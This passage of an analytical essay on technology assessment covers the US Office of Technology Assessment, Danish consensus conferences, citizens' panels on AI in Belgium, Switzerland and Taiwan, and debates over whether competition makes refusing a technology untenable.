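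Congress eventually applied this finding to a different group of workers. By the late 1980s Americans were taking over two million polygraph tests a year, most of them for private employers screening applicants or staff. In February 1988 the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, in *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), quoted the Office's conclusion and recommended a bill that made the same distinction between screening and investigation. The bill barred private employers from using the tests for screening but let them request one, under strict conditions, when investigating a particular loss. The House had passed a version that distinguished between industries instead. The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which Reagan signed that June, kept the Senate's distinction. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, said the act eliminated 85 percent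 of tests. This is probably a projection, since the Senate committee had estimated that 85 percent of tests were for screening.

The Office deserves some credit for where the law drew the line, but much less for its passage. Members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since 1973. A House committee had judged the evidence for polygraphs inadequate in 1965 and 1976, and twelve states had banned most private employers from using them. The senators also heard from the American Medical Association and from a witness who calculated that the tests wrongly labeled at least 400,000 honest workers as deceptive each year. The bill's main sponsor, Edward Kennedy, was a founding member of the Office's board, so he would have known about its work without a report.

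The act also exempted government employers, whose plans the study had examined. The senators reasoned that the Constitution already gave public employees some protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007), the department screened applicants and employees without specific cause until October 2006, four years after the National Academy of Sciences had raised similar doubts.

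The Senate committee also found that businesses in states with a complete ban suffered "no apparent disadvantage" compared with businesses elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because it rests only on the committee having seen nothing to suggest that employees in those states stole more. The hearings showed how easily an employer could get round a state's rules. One applicant for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a test, declined to take one. The company told him he would be assigned to a store in Virginia, where he would have to take the test.

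### The missile-defence reports

The Office's work on missile defence made it lasting enemies. In 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system meant to shield the country from ballistic missiles. The following year the Office published a background paper by Ash Carter, a professor who later became secretary of defense. Carter asked whether the shield would work, and Blair says the evidence at the time was pretty clear that it would not work as first envisioned. Two critical assessments followed, in 1985 and 1988.

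The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the Office's general quality control in 1984 but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the missile-defence programme. It said Carter had disclosed sensitive information, and that experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory and in the programme itself had questioned his accuracy. The Office's director, John Gibbons, had the paper reviewed by three analysts, who advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage thought these reviewers were also unsympathetic to missile defence. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called the Office's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted."

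Bipartisan requests seem to have protected the Office better than careful research did. The polygraph study had also contradicted a president, so that alone cannot explain the hostility to Carter's report. But a senior Republican had joined in requesting the polygraph study, and the staff could point to published experiments. Carter was judging an unbuilt system that was the centrepiece of Reagan's defence policy. Heritage objected especially to reports that the Office's board had neither requested nor reviewed, and singled out Carter's.

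The Office's work on missile defence also won it at least one Republican supporter. In 1995 Curt Weldon, who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, argued against abolishing the Office. He told colleagues that much of the case for adding $800 million to missile-defence budgets had come from its studies, including one on the spread of missiles around the world.

### Why Congress closed the Office

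Of the three main charges critics made against the Office, slowness had the most substance. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Committee on Science, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. The delay did no obvious harm in the polygraph case, since Congress took more than four years to act on a study that took nine months. Delay would matter far more with AI, because a model that was the best available when a committee requested a full assessment would probably be obsolete before the report came out.

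The charge of duplication is harder to accept. Ron Packard, who managed the House spending bill, said other congressional agencies could do the same job. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed and argued that giving the work to the Congressional Research Service would harm that agency. Blair explains that the Research Service mostly summarises published work, whereas the Office brought experts together to assess questions on which little had been published.

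The charge of bias arose partly because Democrats had dominated Congress for most of the Office's life and so had chaired most of the committees that could request studies. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House from 1995, described the Office as a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats". Blair, who was there, denies that partisanship shaped the missile-defence reports and doubts that they were the main reason for the closure.

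Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and a month later their senators voted to recommend abolishing the Office. It cost less than 1 percent of the legislative budget and was about a twentieth the size of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The auditor lost far more staff in the same period, but Blair thinks the leadership also wanted to be able to say it had eliminated an entire agency.

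The decision was close. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired the board, proposed an amendment to move the Office's work to the Library of Congress, and the House agreed by a wide margin. The Republican leadership then held a second vote, which the presiding member cut off with the amendment one vote behind and two supporters still on their way to vote. After an uproar, the House voted again the next day and passed the amendment comfortably. The Congressional Research Service's history reports that the amendment failed, but the Senate report it quotes confirms that the House adopted it. The Senate set aside a similar proposal. A last attempt to save the Office failed on a tie vote in the committee that reconciled the two bills. The Office closed on September 29, 1995.

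In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the Office stayed neutral in order to survive. It served many committees whose members disagreed, and any of them might turn against it if it took sides. The strategy worked for two decades, but it also left the Office vulnerable, because the Office never gave any one faction decisive help and so none had a strong reason to defend it. Houghton said the staff took pride in reports that both sides of a debate cited, such as the one on the North American Free Trade Agreement. If Bimber was right, those reports were the least likely to win the Office committed allies.

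Blair's account supports much of this. The Office's main users were committee leaders, and about a third of the members seated in 1995 were new and had never heard of it. But the votes show that it had many defenders, including conservatives such as Henry Hyde and Orrin Hatch. It lacked support mainly among the new leaders and new members, who had never needed it.

Competitive pressure had little to do with the Office's closure. Nobody closed it because its advice had made American industry fall behind, and by 1995 Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands all had bodies modelled on it or adapted from it. The closure shows that domestic politics can end an advisory body, but it is weak evidence about whether a country can keep refusing a technology that its rivals use.

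### The successor and the attempts at revival

Other agencies had not already been doing the Office's work, since Congress later had to rebuild that capacity. In 2001 Congress told its auditor, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to try a single technology assessment. The GAO published one on biometric border controls the following year, but had produced only 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. Blair thinks the GAO has not matched the Office's peer review or access to outside advisers.

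The GAO has since assessed machine learning in medical diagnosis, in 2022, and generative AI's environmental and human effects, in 2025. Like the old Office, it sets out policy options. In the 2025 assessment it had trouble estimating how much energy and water generative AI uses, because developers disclose so little. The old Office's board could subpoena reluctant sources. It never did, but Blair recalls that a call from a board member who also chaired a committee usually produced the information. Most of what he needed was in government agencies, though, while much of what an assessor would want to know about AI is inside private companies.

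More reports may not help if nobody in Congress has time to use them. In a 2019 study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening the existing agencies and creating a post for a science adviser who would help committees hire experts. It did not consider reviving the Office, because Congress had declined to do so for more than two decades.

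Members of Congress keep trying to fund the Office. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 representatives asked for the same sum again (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office*). The next month, the House Appropriations Committee instead backed a 49 percent cut to the GAO, which had taken over the Office's work.

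Interest grew in 2026. In July the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, in its draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, proposed giving the GAO's technology team a permanent basis in law. Its companion draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create the science adviser that the Academy had recommended. Tudor's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* (2026) argued for reviving the old Office to help Congress understand AI. In October representatives from both parties proposed a new Congressional Office of Technology (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members get into the habit of bringing it their questions early. That habit would address the weakness Blair describes,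 but more requests from members would leave even less time for the early warnings Peterson wanted to give.

### Advice without the power to refuse

Critics of this approach object that advice changes little because legislators can ignore it. The Office's record partly supports them. Congress followed the Office's polygraph findings for private employers but left the government's own tests alone, and it was still adding money to missile defence ten years after the Office's first critical report. In both cases the findings had most effect where influential members already wanted to act. The polygraph study helped these members by identifying which tests they could ban with the evidence on their side, but it did not give them the will to ban any.

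Supporters of expert advice can reply that Congress is supposed to be free to ignore its advisers. Expertise in polygraphs does not settle whether to risk accusing ten innocent employees to catch one guilty one, because that is a question about values. An office with a veto would have taken such decisions away from elected representatives. Congress would also never have created it, since members accepted the Office only after its sponsors promised that it would have no veto.

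This is a good reason to leave the final decision with Congress, but it does not solve the problem of late or unrequested advice. A committee that never asks about an AI system will get no report on it, however good the experts are. The reply also assumes that elected members know what the public would want if it understood the choice. The Office's critics complained that the Office had no good way of finding this out.

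## The case for judgement by ordinary citizens: European participatory assessment

Richard Sclove, who made that complaint, thinks experts have no special authority on whether a society should want a technology, because the answer depends on what its people value. One of his examples is typhoid in American cities in the late 19th century. Sewage was contaminating the drinking water, so state governments appointed regional authorities to clean it up, and public health improved dramatically. But decisions about water, and later about roads, ports and telephones, moved from town governments, where workers had a voice, to distant bodies that listened mainly to the wealthy. Engineers could predict cleaner water, but they had no special insight into how much local control was worth giving up for it. Sclove believes the water could have been managed without that loss, had anyone debated it.

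He thinks consulting experts who disagree with one another does not solve the problem, because they still have a lot in common. They are richer and better educated than most people, and they usually want governments to fund their field and otherwise leave it alone. He also thinks they unconsciously play down ethical questions, where they have no advantage over other people. That last claim is hard to test, but the others are plausible enough to conclude that a panel of experts is a poor substitute for the public.

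Denmark's parliament put this view into practice in 1986 by setting up the Danish Board of Technology to inform public debate as well as advise legislators. The Board sought expertise from users, consumers and lay people as well as academics, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, compiled for EPTA, a network of European assessment bodies. Lars Klüver, the Board's director, later advised Sclove on how European practice had developed. The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference.

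### From invitation to verdict

The Board looked for topics that parliament would soon have to deal with and that were neither too narrow, such as the toxicity of a single chemical, nor too broad, such as a national environmental strategy. It then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public-interest group and one of the Board's staff.

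To find the citizens, the Board advertised in newspapers or wrote to about 2,000 people chosen at random. Anyone interested had to send a one-page letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. From the 100 to 200 replies, the Board picked about 15 people who roughly reflected the population in age, occupation and so on, and who had no particular knowledge of the subject or stake in it. Office workers and garbage collectors sat with university graduates. Sclove acknowledges that this was not a scientific sample, since everyone on the panel had been motivated enough to write in.

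The panel met for two weekends before the conference. On the first, members discussed a background paper with a neutral facilitator and began drafting questions. The Board used these questions to decide which experts to invite. On the second, members read more and refined their questions, and the experts then prepared answers in ordinary language.

The conference lasted four days and was open to the public and the press. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examined the experts and then dismissed them. The citizens spent the rest of that day and all of the next writing a report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, that recorded where they agreed and where they still differed. On the last morning, the experts could correct factual mistakes but not comment on the conclusions. The panel then presented the report at a national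 press conference, usually in the parliament building.

The process took between two months and a year, which was faster than most full assessments by the American Office. The citizens also had more control over the inquiry than an American advisory panel did, because they wrote the questions. But the Board chose the topic and commissioned the paper the citizens started from.

### Gene technology in Denmark

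The first conference, in 1987, considered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament was setting up a national biotechnology research programme at the time and later excluded genetically modified animals from it. Sclove credits the conferences of the late 1980s with this decision and with a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices.

The research decision was a mild refusal, because a company could still pay for the work itself. How much the panel influenced the decision is also hard to tell. Sclove's evidence is mainly that the vote followed the verdict, and Danish legislators were already wary of the subject. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* describes a Danish law from about the same period that banned the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment unless the minister approved a special case. The panel may have helped legislators who already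 wanted to refuse.

Later panels drew finer distinctions. In 1992 citizens considering genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as objects, and eventually to treat one another that way. They also feared that altered animals released into the wild might displace other species. But they saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field, and they supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. Selective adoption requires this kind of case-by-case judgement, which these citizens exercised without previous expertise.

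Companies sometimes responded to a panel before parliament did. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology firm, reconsidered its research strategy in the early 1990s after a panel condemned designing animals to withstand industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. Firms that expect to sell to the public have their own reasons to care what informed customers think.

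In September 1995 the Danish Board of Technology asked a panel of citizens whether Denmark should allow gene therapy at all. This is the question a screening body would answer, but the panel lacked such a body's power to decide. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* presents the panel's verdict as a contribution to decisions that parliament and researchers would make.

### Influence on parliament and the public

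*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the most thorough study of the conferences' influence. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length, and polled a representative sample of Danes to find out how many had heard of the conferences. He concluded that public participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their own assessment. He also thought it was more likely to work where civil society was strong and articulate.

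Sclove reports that the members Joss interviewed generally appreciated the conferences, and that several eagerly pulled reports down from their office shelves. In 1995 surveys, about 35 percent of the Danish public knew of the procedure. That is a high figure for a method of advising a legislature, but the Board had worked hard to reach the public, subsidising more than 600 local debates on biotechnology alone.

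Neither result shows that members voted differently because of a panel. A legislator can value a report as a clear summary and still vote with the party. Sclove also cites a 1991 European Commission study which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policy. The debates may have helped, but Danes may also have supported the policy because it was cautious or because they already trusted their government more.

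Danish political culture makes it harder to know how well the model would work in other countries. Horst and Irwin, in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, connect it with the idea of the *folkelig*, roughly "of the people", and treat consensus as a political ideal with its own history. Organisers in at least 16 other countries had adapted the method by 2010. They could copy the weekends and the press conference much more easily than the 600 local debates or a parliament used to listening to citizens.

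### How far experts steered the 2003 panel

If experts choose what a citizen panel hears, the panel might simply repeat the experts' opinions. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, looked for signs of this at a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, which puts a money value on things such as clean air and wildlife so that governments can compare costs and benefits. He attended the public sessions, analysed the documents and interviewed the project's coordinator. The panel's discussions were private, so he had to infer from the final text which experts had convinced the citizens.

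The subject was already political. The government that came to power in 2001 had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute under the controversial statistician Bjørn Lomborg that relied largely on cost-benefit analysis. The Board wanted to avoid a fight over the method, so it asked about strengths and weaknesses, and it began its briefing paper by assuming that the method would become more influential. The citizens were free to reject environmental economics altogether, but Blok thinks this framing made rejection look naive. The citizens gave it qualified support, writing that economists could be useful as long as they published their uncertainties, worked with other disciplines and left the ethical decisions to politicians.

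Nine of the 19 experts were economists, but they fared worst. One dispute was over the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits for each year of delay. At 3 percent, damage worth 1 million kroner a century from now counts as only about 52,000 kroner today. An environmental sociologist suggested a rate of zero, at which the damage would count in full. The economists then had to argue about the right rate in front of the panel. The citizens included the disagreement in their report and repeated some of the sociologist's points about ethics almost word for word.

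Blok's evidence shows that the experts supplied some of the panel's language, but not that they controlled its judgement. The citizens heard more from economists than from anyone else, yet a sociologist persuaded them. If they had simply deferred to authority, they would probably have been kinder to the economists. The coordinator said members lost respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen. Some of the economists complained that the citizens would not listen.

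The planning committee had a less visible influence, because the panel chose its experts from the committee's suggestions. A committee that wanted a particular answer could do more by leaving experts off the list than by lecturing the panel. Blok noticed that the list included no ecological economists, a rival school with several members in Denmark, but he left open whether including them would have changed the verdict.

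The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the report. The coordinator called this unusual and disappointing. Blok suggests that the parties had already taken firm positions on environmental economics and so had little use for a careful account of its strengths and weaknesses.

### An open debate in Britain

Britain tried a much more open method in the same year with *GM Nation?*, a government-sponsored debate on genetically modified crops. The organisers held public meetings around the country and invited anyone to fill in a questionnaire. Most participants were hostile to the crops. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, who helped evaluate the debate, surveyed the wider public and found more ambivalence and less outright opposition. People with strong views were the most likely to attend, so the organisers learned more about committed opponents than about everyone else.

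The government afterwards decided neither to ban nor to approve the crops as a group, but to judge each one separately, as European law already required. Opponents could reasonably feel that their efforts had achieved little. But if the government had followed the views expressed at the meetings, it would have been relying on a self-selected group. Danish organisers reduced this problem by selecting participants from their volunteers, though they could not select anyone who had ignored the invitation.

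### How the Board lost its public funding

The Danish Board was a temporary body until a 1995 law made it more permanent. According to Participedia, a reference site on public participation, the Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the government dissolved it. EPTA dates the abolition to June 20, 2012, when a non-profit foundation took over the Board's work. The government probably made the decision in 2011, with legal effect from 2012.

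The foundation had to fund itself through contracts and grants. It expected an annual turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) from clients such as local authorities and the European Commission, and it planned rules to keep its results independent of the clients paying for them. In early 2013 it was still working out its future relationship with parliament.

EPTA attributes the closure to "block politics". The Danish left and right had been drawing further apart for ten years, and as members worked less across party lines, they had less use for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen remarkably over the previous five years. This account fits what happened to the 2003 report, which was ignored by parties that had already made up their minds. It also shows the limits of the goodwill Joss found in the 1990s, since members could appreciate the Board's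 reports and still let the Board close when money was short or attention had moved elsewhere.

The Dutch, Swiss and German bodies kept their public roles, and part of the reason may be that larger institutions host them. The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands is administratively part of the national academy of sciences, and TA-SWISS is attached to the Swiss academies. In Germany, a research institute in Karlsruhe runs the parliament's assessment office under contract. The Danish Board had no such host, so a government could close it without disturbing a larger institution. The German parties also normally agree on their office's topics, which gives each of them some reason to want the next report. These differences may help explain why some bodies lasted, but there are too few national cases to separate their effect from that of the general health of each country's politics.

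The politicians the Board served no longer felt they needed it, as happened with the American Office. Competitive pressure does not seem to have played any part in the Board's loss of status.

### Citizens' panels on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected Belgians met for three weekends between February and April and produced nine messages for European leaders. According to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), the first message was that AI should assist people at work without replacing them. The citizens also wanted Europe to lead in AI research and to encourage private investment.

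Petit and Oleart (2026) attended all three weekends and criticise the panel in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. "Citizenwashing" is their term for using a panel to make an existing policy look as if the public had chosen it. The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, which left little room to ask whether some of it should be developed at all. They provided no initial briefing on what AI was, but handed out a list of books and films that included *Black Mirror* and a book by the president of Microsoft. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital-rights groups. When the organisers thought the citizens were too negative about AI in the early sessions, they changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion.

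That change is the most damaging detail, because it suggests that the organisers had a view of what the citizens should conclude. The other evidence is weaker. Sixty Belgians might have wanted investment and European leadership no matter who spoke to them. Petit and Oleart could also follow only the French-speaking working groups, although they heard similar arguments in the plenary sessions. Still, the Danish method would have prevented some of this, because the Board chose which experts to invite based on the panel's own questions.

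It is hard to find anything a government did because of the Belgian panel. The Belgian foreign ministry said the citizens' vision would inform Belgian and European policy. But European negotiators had already agreed on the main law on AI in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The organisers described the result as a message to society, not only to politicians.

A Swiss assembly recruited more carefully but had even weaker ties to government. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how a technical university in Lausanne and the University of Geneva brought together 40 French-speaking residents for four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Only 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing to attend, about 2.5 percent of the people invited. Half of these volunteers had a university-level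 education. A weighted lottery reduced that share to 37.5 percent in the final group, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire, but it could not correct for the 90 percent of invited people who never replied.

The 40 citizens made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master", and asked that everyone remain free to choose whether to use it. They did not propose banning any particular kind of AI. On average, they viewed AI more favourably after the assembly than before. A sceptic might attribute this change to the organisers' influence, since the head of the centre that organised the assembly gave the introductory lecture, but participants rated the organisers'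 neutrality very highly. The government had not committed to respond, and the organisers offered the proposals as a basis for future debate.

Of the citizen panels on AI, Taiwan's has the strongest claim to have led to a law. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes an online meeting on March 23, 2024. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages at random, and 447 people took part in 44 small groups. They discussed how large platforms should deal with false and manipulated content. Some preferred that platforms regulate themselves, while others wanted heavy fines. The groups also called for suspending any AI system found to damage the integrity of information until someone had reviewed and improved it. That proposal came closer to screening than anything the Belgian or Swiss citizens proposed.

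Taiwan's anti-fraud act was narrower. It took effect on July 31, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, and placed duties on online advertising platforms and other businesses. The ministry had said the draft would bar platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and require them to disclose when an advertisement used a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a person. Audrey Tang, the ministry's founding head, says that more than 85 percent of the assembly were happy with the package of measures and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025.

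Tang is describing a project of Tang's own ministry. The ministry said that the cabinet had recently proposed the draft act and that the assembly's opinions would "correspond to" it, so the citizens may have helped a bill that was already on its way. The assembly also can't take all the credit for the drop in scams, because the government made platforms verify advertisers' real names and shared known fraud patterns with them. Still, a ministry commissioned this panel on a problem it was about to legislate on, which gave the panel's members a much better chance of being heard than the Swiss citizens had.

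The political theorist Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart quote, makes a more general objection that applies even to well-run panels. She argues that everyone who was not selected has to defer blindly to those who were. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes. Joss would answer by leaving the decision with parliament, which is accountable to every voter.

Some supporters now want panels to do far more. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a 2026 call for a permanent British assembly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose a global one, independent of governments and AI companies, to help decide how fast developers build the most powerful models. They compare the race between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which the hunters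 can catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each will leave to chase a hare only if he doubts the others. They argue that both governments would prefer a joint slowdown to a temporary lead, but each needs assurance that the other is slowing down too. Evaluators hired by the companies could not give a rival government that assurance, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides can believe.

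Their argument holds only if both governments prefer the joint slowdown to winning the race. A government that would rather win has no use for assurance, except perhaps to learn that its rival has stopped. Washington and Beijing would also both have to take the assembly seriously, but the Danish panel of 2003 could not get its own parliament's environment group to discuss its report.

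## The case against screening: rivals adopt anyway, and refusal has costs

Landemore and Tang hope that rival governments can slow down together, but many opponents of screening doubt that rivals will do so for long. They argue that if one side refuses a technology, another will use it, and the first will have to follow or decline. Other opponents would object even if every refusal lasted, because a society that turns down an invention loses benefits it never learns about. These are separate arguments, and evidence for one can count against the other.

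### How competition narrows the choice

Allan Dafoe has made the most careful version of the first argument. A political scientist by training, he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he explained his theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He was responding to two generations of scholars. Older writers, such as Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, described technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Their successors studied how particular inventions came about, and found people with competing ideas who ran into many dead ends. Nobody knew at the outset what a bicycle would end up looking like. They concluded that societies choose their technologies, and mostly used "determinism" as a criticism.

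Dafoe accepts the close-up histories but thinks they leave the large patterns unexplained. Over the long run, people have travelled faster, put up taller buildings and used more energy. Some trends continued even though they seem to have hurt a lot of people. The spread of farming, for example, probably left the typical person in worse health for thousands of years, which is hard to explain if history is the sum of what everyone wanted.

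Dafoe argues that a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Most groups can ignore an invention at first. But if one group gains an advantage by using it, the others must either adopt it too or gradually lose resources to that group. Dafoe calls this theory military-economic adaptationism. It could explain how farming spread without making farmers healthier, since farming societies only had to out-compete their neighbours.

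The theory applies to many groups over long periods. It is little help in judging whether one congregation can do without telephones for 20 years, and much more useful for judging whether every state in the world could have done without steam power for 200. It also applies only when the technology gives its users a real advantage and they compete with the people who refused it. Dafoe still wants reformers to act, but to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect and avoid fights in which the system would cancel it out.

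### How fast refusers fall behind

Even a small difference in growth can put severe pressure on countries that refuse a technology. Suppose two groups of countries each produce half the world's output. One group refuses the technology and grows by 1 percent a year, while the other adopts it and grows by 3 percent. After a century, the refusers' output has multiplied by 2.7 and the adopters' by 19, so the refusers' share of the total has fallen from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

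If refusers and adopters start out equal and the adopters grow faster by a rate *g* per year, the refusers' share after *t* years is about 1/(1 + e^(*gt*)). With a gap of 2 percentage points, their share falls to 38 percent after 25 years and 27 percent after 50. With a gap of 10 points, it falls to 12 percent after 20 years. With a gap of 0.2 points, it is still 45 percent after a century.

The size of the growth gap therefore matters a great deal. Refusing one technology would rarely slow a whole economy by 2 points a year for a hundred years, because the refusers would have to go all that time without finding a substitute or changing their minds. This favours screening technologies one at a time, since a society that refuses a few and accepts the rest may hardly fall behind. Refusing a technology that improves nearly every kind of work would cost much more.

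The refusers in the example also become richer, so their falling share hurts them only if the adopters can use their greater wealth against them. A neighbour with seven times the military budget is dangerous, but one that makes seven times as much furniture may do no harm beyond taking some customers. A community can also grow in numbers while its share of output falls, as the Amish have probably done.

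### When both sides would rather refrain

Competition does not always make restraint hopeless, because rivals may want different things. Two standard game theory models show the difference. The table shows how each side ranks the four possible outcomes, with 4 as the best.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
| We adopt, they refrain | 4 | 3 |
| Both adopt | 2 | 2 |
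| We refrain, they adopt | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by adopting, whether or not the other does. Both therefore adopt and receive a payoff of 2, although both would have received 3 by refraining. Assurance does not help, because a side certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it. Both will refrain only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty large enough to make adopting alone unattractive.

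In the stag hunt, the model Landemore and Tang use, assurance that a rival will refrain can be enough for a side to refrain too. If the numbers in the table show the size of each gain as well as its rank, a side should refrain whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to refrain.

Rivals find it harder to assure one another that all will refrain as their number grows. If each of ten rivals has a 95 percent chance of refraining, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is about 60 percent. Under Dafoe's theory, restraint can fail if just one group adopts the technology and benefits from it, which is a reason to expect restraint to last longer among two powers than among twenty.

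### Do states adopt faster when they feel threatened?

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of this reasoning on almost two centuries of data. They note that new technologies hurt established businesses, which lobby governments to block them. A government that fears other states has more reason to resist this lobbying. In their model, a much weaker state backs down in a dispute, while closely matched states may fight, so they expected governments to encourage new technology most when power was spread evenly among states.

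They recorded the amount per person of 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, adding about 16,000 new observations to an existing dataset. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that a country that replaced telegrams with telephone calls would not appear technologically behind.

They measured each state's power by its share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, steel production and energy use. From these shares they calculated an index of concentration, which is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state holds everything. They used regression to compare the index with the yearly growth in each technology's use, allowing for war, civil war, democracy and adoption in other countries.

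Countries did adopt faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in the index from 0.28 to 0.24, one standard deviation, went with a rise in average annual growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 percent. At the faster rate, the use of a technology doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. The effect was larger than that of a comparable change in democracy or war. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, made it about a fifth larger. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption, with no sign of the reverse.

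The main regression has more than 82,000 observations, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests. The index has the same value for every country in a given year, so it varies only across the 188 years studied, when many other things were also changing. Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis with one observation per year and found much the same relationship. They also got similar results when they excluded steel and energy, which are hard to separate from technology itself. These checks make the finding more credible, though they cannot rule out some other cause that affected every country at once.

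The study also measures how fast countries adopted technologies, which is different from whether they refused any. It supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry pushes governments towards new technology, but it does not show that a government determined to refuse one had to give in. Milner and Solstad's account of Swedish railways comes closer to showing this. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Sweden was not under attack, but the war unsettled the balance of power in Europe, and parliament soon agreed to invest. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications.

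Members had known for years that railways could move troops, so the change did not come from a new discovery. But Sweden had never banned railways. It had given a promoter royal permission to build them, and he had failed to raise the money. The war ended a refusal to pay for railways, and that kind of refusal is probably easier to reverse than one based on a society's values.

### Losses that nobody sees

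The second argument applies even to a country with no rivals. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends *permissionless innovation*, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems if they appear. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to refuse a technology, whereas Risse would put it on the innovator.

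One reason to prefer Thierer's rule is that the victims of refusal are hard to find. People injured by a dangerous medicine that a regulator approved can complain, and newspapers can print their names, but when the regulator refuses a good medicine, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment was possible. A cautious official can therefore do great harm without anyone noticing. Larry Ruff's warning to Congress about the limits of foresight applies here too, since an assessor will fail to foresee many benefits as well as harms.

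The other reason is that gatekeepers may end up protecting established businesses. Milner and Solstad quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that owners of equipment for an old technique stand to lose from a new one. Because they cannot win in the market, he says, they have to resist it politically. They may ask for import restrictions, a monopoly or impossible safety standards. Milner and Solstad also cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that such lobbying accounts for about half the observed variation in how technologies spread.

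Opponents of railways in Sweden warned that they would spread cholera, while large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation. Once built, the railways cut freight rates by more than half and journey times by about nine-tenths. In the decades before that, Swedish farmers and travellers lost money and time to the delay without knowing how much.

This argument weakens the claim that refusal cannot last. If lobbies can slow the spread of technology as much as Comin and Hobijn estimate, domestic politics can sustain a refusal for a long time despite competition. An opponent of screening can still make both arguments, but not about the same technology over the same period, because if competition soon ends a refusal, large hidden losses have little time to build up.

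Adoption also has hidden losses, such as the local control that Sclove thinks American towns gave up for clean water. Problems cannot always be corrected later, either. Once an open-weight model is released, for example, it may be too late. Taylor Dotson (2015), a scholar of science and technology, connects permissionless innovation with technological determinism, which critics have long considered undemocratic. People who believe a technology is unavoidable have little reason to debate whether they want it.

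Thierer's argument is strongest against distant officials who lose nothing themselves when they refuse a technology. It applies less to an Amish congregation, whose members give up the technology themselves and can see what their neighbours gain from it.

### Is the future of AI already written?

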